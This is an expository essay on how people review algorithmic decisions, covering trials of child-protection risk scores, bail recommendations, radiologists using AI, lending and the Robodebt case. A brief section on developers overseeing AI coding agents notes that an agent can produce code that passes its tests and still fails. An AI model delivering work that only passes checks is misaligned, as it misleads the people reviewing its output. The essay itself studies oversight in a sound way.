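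A better test would show the same reviewers both wrong inputs and uncertain forecasts. The nearest evidence comes from Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the sentences recommended to judges. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a study of these mistakes found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. Judges can evidently resist some wrong inputs too. But even when reviewers could check the facts, they corrected errors in one direction much more than in the other. The Maryland judges mostly corrected errors that were too harsh, and the Allegheny workers mostly corrected scores that were too low, which meant investigating more families.

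## Randomised trials inside working organisations

Researchers cannot tell from records what would have happened if a reviewer had decided the other way. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender, which never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The bail study avoided this problem because a court rota happened to assign judges almost at random. In a randomised trial, researchers deliberately assign the groups at random, so a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from whatever the researchers varied.

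A trial that shows staff the tool's output in only some cases tests whether the tool improves their decisions, while one that lets staff override the output in only some cases tests whether they improve the tool's decisions. In the earlier example of scans, doctors alone were correct 70% of the time, the tool alone 85% and doctors with the tool 80%. The first kind of trial would find a gain of 10 percentage points from giving doctors the tool, and the second would find a loss of 5 from letting them override it. Courts and child protection agencies can rarely run the second kind, because the law requires a person to decide.

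### A risk score for child protection teams

In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report a trial of access to an algorithmic tool in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial lasted 17 months and ended in March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. The researchers randomised households with a total of 4,681 children, and each household kept its original assignment if it was reported again.

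A team first heard the full allegation read aloud. One member then looked up each child's score, which ran from 1 to 20 and was unavailable for households in the control group. The predicted chance of removal from home within two years ranged from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. The score relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection, and workers could look up nearly all of this history themselves. It did not use the new allegation. Unlike in Allegheny, no score triggered a mandatory label, and workers did not have to consult the tool. Their notes recorded a score in at least 73% of the decisions where one was available.

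Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by children's later hospital visits, which officials do not control the way they control removals. Children in the control group averaged 0.166 admissions with an injury. Access to the score lowered this by 0.034, or 21%, although a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% fall. An index combining six kinds of visit, including emergencies and treatment for self-harm, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not how to combine them.

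All six kinds of visit became less common, and a check supported the results. For 11% of the children in the group with access, workers tried to see the score but a temporary fault prevented it, and these children did about as well as the control group. The researchers found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

The evidence on disparities is weaker. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, they investigated both groups at similar rates. However, only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some of the groups behind this comparison may contain as few as 23 children. Differences in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by 50% to 80%, but these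 changes could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported them as highly significant because of an error involving a statistical command.

### Whether the teams followed the score

The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and in both groups the score was only weakly related to which ones they chose. Yet they seem to have chosen better with the tool. Among children the teams did not investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had access to the score. Among those they did investigate, investigators found injuries on about 11% when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not.

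Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation and on what had changed. Teams with access to the score more often mentioned family structure in their notes and used words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all of the reduction in harm came from complex cases, such as those in which the notes expressed uncertainty. This fits their explanation, but they cannot rule out that simply seeing a number, whatever its value, reminded workers to consider the family's history.

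The researchers could not directly test whether the county would have done better by following the score alone, so they estimated what would have happened if it had investigated the 30% of control-group children with the highest scores. They knew the outcomes wherever the workers had made the same choice as the score would have. For children whom only the workers had investigated, they assumed that not investigating would have done no harm, which favours the score. For children whom only the score would have selected, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation. Under realistic assumptions, workers with the tool still did better than the score alone, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

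A mandatory investigation rule like Allegheny's might have helped teams that lacked the score. When these teams left children with a score of 20 uninvestigated, the children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had access to the score, it was only 0.1 above average, so forcing them to investigate the remaining families would probably have achieved little.

In another trial, staff responded more directly to a score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.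 But later reports are a less reliable measure than hospital visits, because they depend on who is in contact with the family and whether those people decide to call.

Neither trial can show how well staff catch a tool's errors. The Colorado tool, for example, made no recommendation, so workers had nothing specific to override.

### One judge, with and without a recommendation

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", which needs no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a trial that randomised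 whether the judge saw the scores and recommendation. Kosuke Imai, one of the colleagues, had led an earlier analysis of the trial.

The judge can mistakenly give a signature bond to somebody who then misses court or commits a crime, or require bail from somebody who would have behaved without it. Only the first mistake appears in the records. But because the cases were divided at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. If more of these people get signature bonds in one group than in the other, fewer of them must be facing needless bail in that group.

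Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 560 people who behave and 140 who do not. In 1,000 cases with the score, the figures are 575 and 145. The score has prevented 15 needless bail decisions and added 5 mistaken releases, a net reduction of 10 mistakes. This reduction can be calculated without knowing how many needless bail decisions remain. The method requires that showing the judge the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and not, for example, because the judge tells them about it.

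In the real data, the score made no significant difference to the judge's mistakes, overall or within any of the racial and gender groups examined. It did make the judge agree with the recommendation somewhat more often.

| Recommendation | Judge decided otherwise without seeing it | Judge decided otherwise after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 57% (195 of 344) | 48% (162 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

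Most of the judge's apparent overrides of cash bail recommendations probably reflect the judge's usual preference for signature bonds, not a response to the tool. The judge departed from almost half of these recommendations after seeing them (second column), but from even more without seeing them (first column). A record of overrides alone can therefore make it look as though a judge examined and rejected recommendations that had little effect on the decision.

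Ben-Michael and colleagues could also estimate how the formula's recommendations would have performed alone, but only within a range, because nobody knows how defendants would have behaved on a signature bond when the formula recommended one and the judge required bail. Even at the end of the range most favourable to the formula, it would have produced more needless bail than the judge did. When the researchers judged decisions by new violent crime, the judge did better if a needless bail decision counted as at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For missed hearings, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, the researchers could not tell whether the judge or the formula did better. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older language model, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

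This result may differ from that of the bail study, in which an algorithm did better than most judges, because that study compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25% when deciding without the score. The formula may therefore have done badly because its threshold was too strict, even if its scores ranked defendants well. The result also comes from one judge and interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

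### Merchants, lenders and loan officers

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha studied a field experiment on merchants' power to override a data-driven tool at a retailer of replacement car parts. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) emphasises the merchants' private information about how products are likely to sell. This information would be most useful for newer products, which have a short sales history. The pattern also fits the pricing theory of Chen and colleagues, in which a manager's knowledge adds less as the software gets more data. The university suggests that buyers could choose which products to stock and let the algorithm distribute them among the shops. The retailer could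 also restrict overrides to growing products, if it could identify them in advance.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment comparing algorithmic and human decisions on car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed similarly on low-risk, simple loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come mainly from riskier or more complex ones. The experiment did not test what staff would achieve by reviewing the algorithm's decisions, but it suggests that people are not necessarily better at deciding complex cases. Colorado's teams did well on complex cases, but they had both the tool's score and an allegation that the tool could not use.

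*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) studied how loan officers work with an algorithm. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate the algorithm's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. In some cases, disagreeing with the algorithm led to better outcomes for both lenders and borrowers. This is good evidence that the way people review recommendations affects the quality of decisions, but it does not show that officers should have the final say, since the algorithm alone might have done better still.

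Overriding an algorithm does not always cost a firm money. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* reports a study with a large European savings bank that compared investment advice from an AI with advice that a human banker helped produce. The findings countered the concern that bankers would override the AI inefficiently.

### Why a short trial can mislead

After using a tool for a year, reviewers may learn which of its recommendations to trust, tire of its alerts or stop checking its answers. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

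They define four effects that a trial could measure at a given date:

- The *immediate effect* compares people using the tool for the first time with people who have never used it.
- The *habituation effect* compares people who have used it throughout with people using it for the first time.
- The *global effect* compares people who have used it throughout with people who have never used it. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
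- The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the tool after using it throughout with people who have never used it.

Suppose reviewers without the tool are right 80% of the time. With it, they are right 86% of the time at first, but after a year they check its answers less carefully and are right only 82% of the time. The immediate effect is 6 points, the habituation effect is −4 and the global effect is 2. A two-week trial would measure a gain of about 6 points, three times what the organisation would eventually get. If reviewers instead learned over time when to trust the tool, a short trial would understate the gain.

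Running the trial longer does not solve the problem if the same people decide cases both with and without the tool. Suppose that, after a year, the reviewers are right only 77% of the time when the tool is unavailable, because they have lost some skill. A trial that randomised cases would show a gain of 5 points (82% against 77%), although the true gain from adopting the tool is 2. This assumes that using the tool in half of cases affects reviewers as much as using it in all of them. If reviewers had instead learned something from the tool that they applied to every case, the trial would understate the tool's benefit.

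This problem could affect both the Colorado and Dane County trials. In Colorado, the reduction in harm was similar across the first three quarters of the trial and disappeared in the last, possibly because there was too little time to observe later hospital visits. Workers said they had not consciously changed how they handled families without a score, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether their handling of these families changed. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases had affected later decisions and found no sign of it, though Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

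Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the decision-makers instead of the cases. Some would have the tool throughout the trial, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it on different dates. Researchers could then measure all four effects by comparing these groups on the same date. The design needs many decision-makers, so it could not work with Dane County's single judge. It also assumes that the tool stays the same and that one person's use of it does not affect another's decisions. The second assumption would be a problem in Colorado, where workers decided in teams whose membership changed daily.

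## Studies that vary expertise, time and authority

A trial of a tool measures its effect on staff with a given amount of training, time and freedom. It cannot show whether the same staff would catch more errors if they knew more, had more time for each case or had less to fear from overriding the tool. Two recent documents list the conditions that ought to matter.

The framework by Gaube and colleagues grew out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight at Dagstuhl, a computer science meeting centre in Germany. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a tool, people need information that could reveal an error, and they must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and the willingness to act, and the intervention must be feasible given the effort and cost. The EDPS lists four conditions: a way to override the tool, the information needed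 to evaluate its output, the freedom to override it when appropriate, and intentions that suit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair. It adds that organisations must allow enough time for review.

The two lists are similar partly because both draw on a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent support. Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on their framework in four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. The template helped reveal unclear responsibilities, but they did not test whether organisations that meet the conditions make fewer mistakes. The conditions are therefore best treated as hypotheses.

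Gaube and colleagues also describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a reviewer gathers evidence until she has enough to act. Her results then depend on how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much evidence she requires before she overrides. If she gets better at telling them apart, she can catch more mistakes without rejecting more right outputs, but if she only requires less evidence, she will do more of both. Expertise and time should mainly affect how well she can tell outputs apart, while the consequences of an override should mainly affect how much evidence she requires.

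### What experts know

A radiologist may be good at reading X-rays, know where a particular tool tends to fail, or have information about the patient that the tool lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied this last factor directly. In it, 227 radiologists diagnosed past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They always saw a chest X-ray, and sometimes also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had used only the X-ray.

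The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition. Agarwal and colleagues compared these estimates with the majority view of five experienced chest specialists. To calculate the majority view, they averaged the specialists' own estimates and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

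Clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to this standard, an improvement of roughly one percentage point on a typical error of about 22. The five specialists had also read the history, which may have made it easier for radiologists who read it to agree with them. But the results were similar with other standards, including one based on the other participants' diagnoses.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to those predictions but did not improve the estimates on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The estimates improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the estimates of those who had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

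Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If they had made only the first mistake, the AI would still have helped them, because they would have adjusted their estimates in the right direction, though not far enough. The second mistake can make them adjust in the wrong direction. Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a large shadow on an X-ray and is 90% sure that the patient has the condition, while the AI's estimate is 40%. Because 40% is well above 20%, she may take the AI's estimate as support for her diagnosis. But that estimate is based on the same shadow and is much lower than hers, which may be a reason to lower her own. The Danish doctors who counted a dipstick result twice made a similar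 mistake.

An ideal combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own judgement would have been more accurate than either alone. The AI ranked a patient with a condition above one without it 85% of the time, and the ideal combination would have done so 88% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is better for most patients to be assessed by either a radiologist or the AI alone than by a radiologist who sees the AI's predictions.

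Participants made the mistakes despite learning about the tool beforehand. They read about how accurate the AI was, looked at 50 X-rays with its predictions and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. Every participant received this training, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. Knowing how accurate a tool is in general is also different from knowing which cases it gets wrong. The traffic-light warnings about ChatGPT's advice, which raised doctors' scores in an earlier experiment, gave information about particular cases.

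Lack of training can also leave people unsure what a tool's output means. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret the scores and sometimes followed them uncritically. Training would probably help, though this example does not show that it would.

### Who gains from a tool

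If skill protects reviewers against a tool's mistakes, experienced reviewers should benefit more from it, or at least be harmed less. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using data on 140 of the radiologists in the same experiment and 15 conditions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the change in a radiologist's average error with the AI ranged from a decrease of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.3 points, a sizeable range given that their average errors without the AI were between 6 and 14 points.

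Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from using the AI. When the three were combined to predict who would benefit more, those radiologists did no better with the AI than the rest.

Radiologists' accuracy without the AI was no better a predictor of how much it helped them. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the gain from the AI on another, because someone who happens to do badly on a set of patients will probably do better on the same patients the next time, with or without help. When skill and gain were measured on the same patients, weaker radiologists appeared to gain most, but this link disappeared when separate sets were used. The AI helped less the further its prediction was from the standard, and inaccurate predictions made the radiologists worse.

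The review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) found that trainees, junior doctors and other less experienced readers generally gained most from AI, mainly because they missed fewer fractures. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), also a review, describes several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many of the studies it compares had only one reader at a given experience level. Yu and colleagues studied only practising radiologists, so their results may not apply to trainees.

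Beginners could gain more from a tool than experts do without being better at correcting it. A beginner who accepts every output of an accurate tool will improve a great deal without catching any of its mistakes. An expert who already reads most scans correctly has less to gain, even if she notices far more of the tool's errors. A hospital choosing reviewers should therefore measure how often they catch the tool's errors and how often they override its correct outputs, as well as how much the tool improves their work.

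Outside medicine, too, qualifications and experience are a poor guide to who will correct an algorithm's errors. The Greek teachers with postgraduate degrees deferred more to an AI's harsh marks, and the better bail judges had not served significantly longer than the others. Angelova and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference between judges to their use of information the algorithm lacked, which also helped the radiologists.

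### How a caseload sets the time for review

The time a reviewer needs depends on what she has to decide. In an example from the EDPS, checking that an image shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. How long she can spend on each case also depends on how many she has to review.

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had no time limit and spent an average of 2.79 minutes on each patient. At that pace, a radiologist could review 150 patients' scans in a seven-hour day. With 300 patients, she would have 1.4 minutes for each. She could hurry through all of them, or examine half properly and approve the rest.

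Suppose a clinician reviews a tool's outputs for 300 patients, 30 of which are wrong, and catches 60% of the mistakes in cases she examines properly. With enough time for every patient, she would catch 18. If she had time to examine only 150, chosen at random, and accepted the tool's output for the rest, she would see about 15 of the mistakes and catch about nine. Her catch rate across the whole caseload would fall from 60% to 30%, although her skill had not changed. She would also wrongly override about half as many correct outputs. If she instead hurried through all 300, the result would depend on which judgements suffered most. She might miss subtle mistakes and still reject correct outputs that looked odd.

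Organisations often buy a tool to speed up decisions, which can leave staff too little time to review its output. If staff used to spend 20 minutes on a case and management expects them to process twice as many with the tool, they have ten minutes for each, including time to read the tool's output. But in the radiology experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's predictions took about 4% longer.

Large technology companies often hire subcontractors to check media that software has flagged as harmful. The EDPS notes that these moderators must assess each item within seconds, often without support for the distress the material causes. It does not report how many errors they miss.

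In Australia, management targets kept staff from carefully checking automated debt notices. Between 2016 and 2019, a system later known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that rewarded quantity over accuracy. The EDPS says staff had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the system. More time per notice might have achieved little under the same targets, because staff could have used it to issue more notices.

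Research on aviation also links time pressure to automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper by Cummings, which argues that people tend not to look for information that contradicts a computer's answer, and that this tendency can get worse when time is short. This is plausible for caseworkers too, but unlike a pilot in an emergency, a caseworker may be able to put a file aside until the next day.

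### Reviewing the work of software agents

Software agents are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks themselves. They can produce code faster than people can read it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. Most had at least seven years of programming experience.

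The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into preparation, such as forbidding the agent to delete certain things, agreeing on a plan with it and dividing a large task into small ones. They reviewed the result afterwards, but many took shortcuts. They checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it, accepted code that passed its tests, or skimmed the files for anything unusual. After asking an agent to fix a mistake, they had to review its work again because it might have changed other parts of the code.

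Some of these shortcuts are sensible, since a good test can reveal a mistake that a tired reader would overlook. But an agent can produce code that passes the tests and still doesn't work, and several developers acknowledged that the method depends on the quality of the tests. One developer gave the same instructions to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, but agreement is reassuring only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

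By their own account, developers checked code more carefully when a mistake could do more harm. One read and approved every line because colleagues who worked on connected systems relied on someone knowing exactly what the code did. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody else would depend on.

The interviews do not show how many errors the developers missed, or whether they would have caught more with extra time. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. At the time of the interviews, in the summer of 2025, the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Longer tasks would leave more code to review and make it harder to rely on a quick look.

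Review may become slower as people do less of the work themselves. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" understanding an agent's code in order to make a very small change, such as altering a font size. Developers who no longer write code may also lose some of the skill they need to judge it, as in Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another way to use a reviewer's time is to make her think about a case before she can accept the tool's answer. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and two co-authors, which found that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI. They group it with controlled studies that mostly use artificial tasks. Less overreliance does not guarantee better decisions, because reviewers may also reject more correct answers.

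Part of the radiology experiment worked in a similar way. Agarwal and colleagues asked 35 radiologists to diagnose 50 patients without the AI, and then to diagnose the same patients with it. To estimate how people combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement, the researchers used data from this group and from 33 radiologists who saw each patient several times, at least two weeks apart. The estimates showed the double counting described above. Recording their own opinion first evidently does not teach people how to combine it with the AI's. However, the researchers did not set out to test whether this order helps, and it may still stop people from accepting the AI's answer without looking at the case.

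### Permission to override and the price of using it

Reviewers who are allowed to override a tool may still have good reasons not to. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Any of these obstacles could have kept advisers from correcting mistakes, so the case does not show which one mattered most.

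A change in Kentucky law provides a cleaner test of how recommendations affect people who remain free to ignore them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. A court employee phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and often mentioned a risk level that a formula had calculated from facts such as earlier missed hearings. The judge then decided within a few minutes whether to require money for release.

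From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for defendants whose risk was low or moderate, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The risk formula stayed the same, and judges could depart from the recommendation by giving the court employee a reason as short as "flight risk". The state had chosen to encourage far more lenient decisions than its judges had been making. The recommendation applied to 90% of defendants, but before the change judges had released only 32% without money bail.

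Albright compared cases just below the boundary between moderate and high risk with those just above it, before and after the change. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase in leniency might have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright therefore looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. Judges' decisions there suggested that they had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for this, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions near the boundary with high risk by 30 to 40% in relative terms.

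A further check was limited to people charged with minor offences who had none of the formula's risk factors. Judges could easily tell without the formula that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient decisions in this group rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright explains the result by the blame a judge can expect. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or being arrested again, and she would lose 10 units of reputation if that happened after she released him without requiring money. Her expected loss from leniency is 2. If requiring money has an expected loss of 1.5, perhaps because it may keep a harmless person in jail, she will require it. Now suppose the law recommends release, so she can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong. If this reduces her possible loss from 10 units to 7, her expected loss from leniency falls to 1.4, and she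 releases him without requiring money even though she still thinks the risk is 20%.

The data fit this explanation better than the idea that recommendations merely inform judges about risk, since most judges already had that information. But they do not prove that blame was the reason. Judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or may have preferred not to give a reason for departing from them. The study also measures how lenient the decisions were, and more lenient decisions are not necessarily more accurate.

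A related change at the American immigration agency ICE had a large effect in the opposite direction. Releases fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release, according to a 2024 study by Hausman that Albright cites. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from removing the recommendation.

### Judges before an election

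Public scrutiny may change how reviewers respond to an algorithm's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The judges' formal power stayed the same throughout, but releasing a defendant whom the algorithm had rated high-risk was probably more politically dangerous before the vote.

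Rates of missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little. In signal detection terms, the election changed how much evidence judges required before releasing someone against the algorithm's advice, without making them noticeably better at telling who was safe to release.

This seems to conflict with the research De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The difference may be what people are held accountable for. A reviewer who must explain her reasoning has a motive to examine the evidence, while a judge facing an election has to worry mainly about crimes committed by people she released, because voters rarely learn that someone she detained would have behaved well.

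Financial incentives for accuracy did not solve the problem in the radiology experiment either. Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some participants a chance to win a $120 bonus, with better odds for more accurate estimates, but the offer did not significantly change the effect of the AI. The radiologists may already have been trying their best, in which case a stronger motive would not have helped them correct mistakes they did not know they were making.

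### Responsibility without control

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, gave unsafe or incorrect advice in a number of cases. Doctors could reject its recommendations. According to the EDPS, the system's providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

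Blame can also make reviewers defer to the tool. Suppose that a reviewer who accepts a wrong output shares the blame with the tool's makers and suffers 1 unit of harm to her career, but if she overrides a right output, she takes all the blame and suffers 3. If she thinks an output is 60% likely to be wrong, overriding it would probably improve the decision. But her expected harm is 1.2 units if she overrides it and only 0.6 if she accepts it. She will override only if she is more than 75% sure that the tool is wrong. Even if her organisation told her that she was free to override, she would still let many suspected mistakes through.

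Sharing responsibility among several people may not help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the work to the other. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, several developers felt they had little control over how an agent worked, and one used an agent that another team had set up, but they still had to decide whether its code was good enough.

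### How the conditions combine

Under Gaube and colleagues' conditions, a reviewer corrects a mistake only if the available information reveals it, she notices it, she interprets it correctly, she is able to act and she is willing to act. If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time once the previous ones have, she will correct only 33% of mistakes. If her employer makes one step perfect, she will correct 41%. If she has so little time that she notices only 10% of the mistakes that the information reveals, she will correct about 4%, and making any other step perfect will raise this only to about 5%.

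In practice, expertise, time and authority also affect one another. An experienced reviewer may need less time to notice a mistake, and a reviewer who expects her manager to reverse her overrides has little reason to look for one. Shortage of time and poor knowledge of a tool's weak points are both plausible causes of the missed errors in Poland and Australia, but several conditions were inadequate at once, so these cases can't isolate the effect of either.

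The causal evidence is stronger for private information, because Agarwal and colleagues randomly varied who had it. But they measured its effect on the accuracy of diagnoses, not on how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, and having the information did not clearly make the radiologists better at using the AI. The Kentucky and election studies provide good evidence that people respond to recommendations and public scrutiny even when their formal powers stay the same. Neither shows that these people became better at recognising mistakes, so making it easier to override a tool is most useful for reviewers who can already tell when it is wrong.

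More time has the same limitation. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about releasing a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line of the agent's code, and the lines "looked legit".

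## Studies of deliberation about a tool or a case

A reviewer who can't recognise a mistake may learn about it from somebody else. A colleague may know that a family has moved, or a claimant may know that the city's records are often out of date. People in a discussion also have to give reasons, which others can check, whereas a lone reviewer can accept an output without having any. People in a discussion can also ask whether the tool should be predicting this outcome at all.

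How much a group gains depends on how it reaches its decision. Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of a tool's wrong outputs and wrongly override 10% of its right ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they vote without talking, the majority will catch about 65% of the wrong outputs and override only 3% of the right ones. But if each reviewer catches only 40% of wrong outputs alone, voting will lower the share caught to 35%. If the original three talk first, and anyone who objects always persuades the other two, they will catch 94% of the wrong outputs but also override 27% of the right ones. Discussion therefore helps most when only sound objections persuade people. If all three reviewers make the same mistakes, perhaps because they trained together, neither voting nor talking will help.

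A group can discuss the tool itself or a single case. Discussing the tool can lead to a change that affects every later case. If the group discusses a single case, it can change that decision immediately, but this takes several people's time and leaves the tool unchanged.

### Rebuilding past admissions decisions

In *Deliberating with AI*, Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023) asked faculty and students at an American public university to build models of past admissions decisions for a master's programme. A model trained on these decisions shows which facts were associated with admission, so the participants could look for habits they thought were wrong. The researchers did not intend the models to select future students.

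The records covered 2,207 people who applied between 2013 and 2019. Each record listed 18 facts about the applicant, including grades, work experience and scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants. Privacy rules kept the researchers from obtaining essays and letters of recommendation. The researchers included gender and ethnicity so that participants could discuss them, although the university may not use either in admissions.

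Seven faculty members and nine students took part in four online sessions, each lasting between two and two and a half hours. Faculty and students met separately. The sessions had five main steps:

1. Participants examined the records and a model that used all 18 facts, which showed how much weight it gave to each.
2. Each participant chose the facts that a model ought to use and gave reasons.
3. The group compared these choices on a shared whiteboard and settled on one list. If people still disagreed after discussion, the majority decided, and the facilitator broke ties.
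4. The facilitator trained one model on each participant's list and another on the group's list.
5. Participants compared their own model with the group's. They looked at the weights, the models' agreement with past decisions, two statistical measures of fairness, and profiles of individual applicants.

The models used linear regression, which multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. With all 18 facts, the models matched the committees' decisions roughly 75% to 80% of the time.

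The GRE attracted the most attention. All three parts had larger positive weights than the standing of the applicant's previous university, and one faculty member took this as a sign that past committees had relied on the test. Another browsed the profiles of applicants the committees had accepted but his models rejected. Many had high scores on the quantitative part of the GRE and lower scores elsewhere, and he concluded that it "looks like we overvalued the GRE Quant".

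This finding is less new than it seems, because the programme had already stopped using the GRE. The weights also surprised faculty members less than they surprised students, probably because most of the faculty had served on admissions committees. They might have named the same problem in an ordinary meeting. Research awards had a small negative weight, which surprised the students, but this does not prove that committees held awards against anyone. Applicants with awards may have had other strengths that the model had already counted.

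Participants also found flaws in the records. All but one wanted the model to consider whether an applicant was the first in the family to go to university, but several called this a poor measure of social class. The records had only two categories for gender and did not include disability. One student found two applicants whom the committees had accepted and the models had rejected, and nothing in their profiles explained the difference. He guessed that the essays had persuaded the committees, which would mean that the models lacked decisive information.

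The two groups disagreed about which mistakes were worse. Nearly all the students preferred a model that accepted some people the committees had rejected, because this would give more applicants a chance. Faculty members preferred the opposite, and one worried about admitting students who would fail. More data could show how often such students fail, but not how to weigh their failure against the exclusion of people who would have succeeded.

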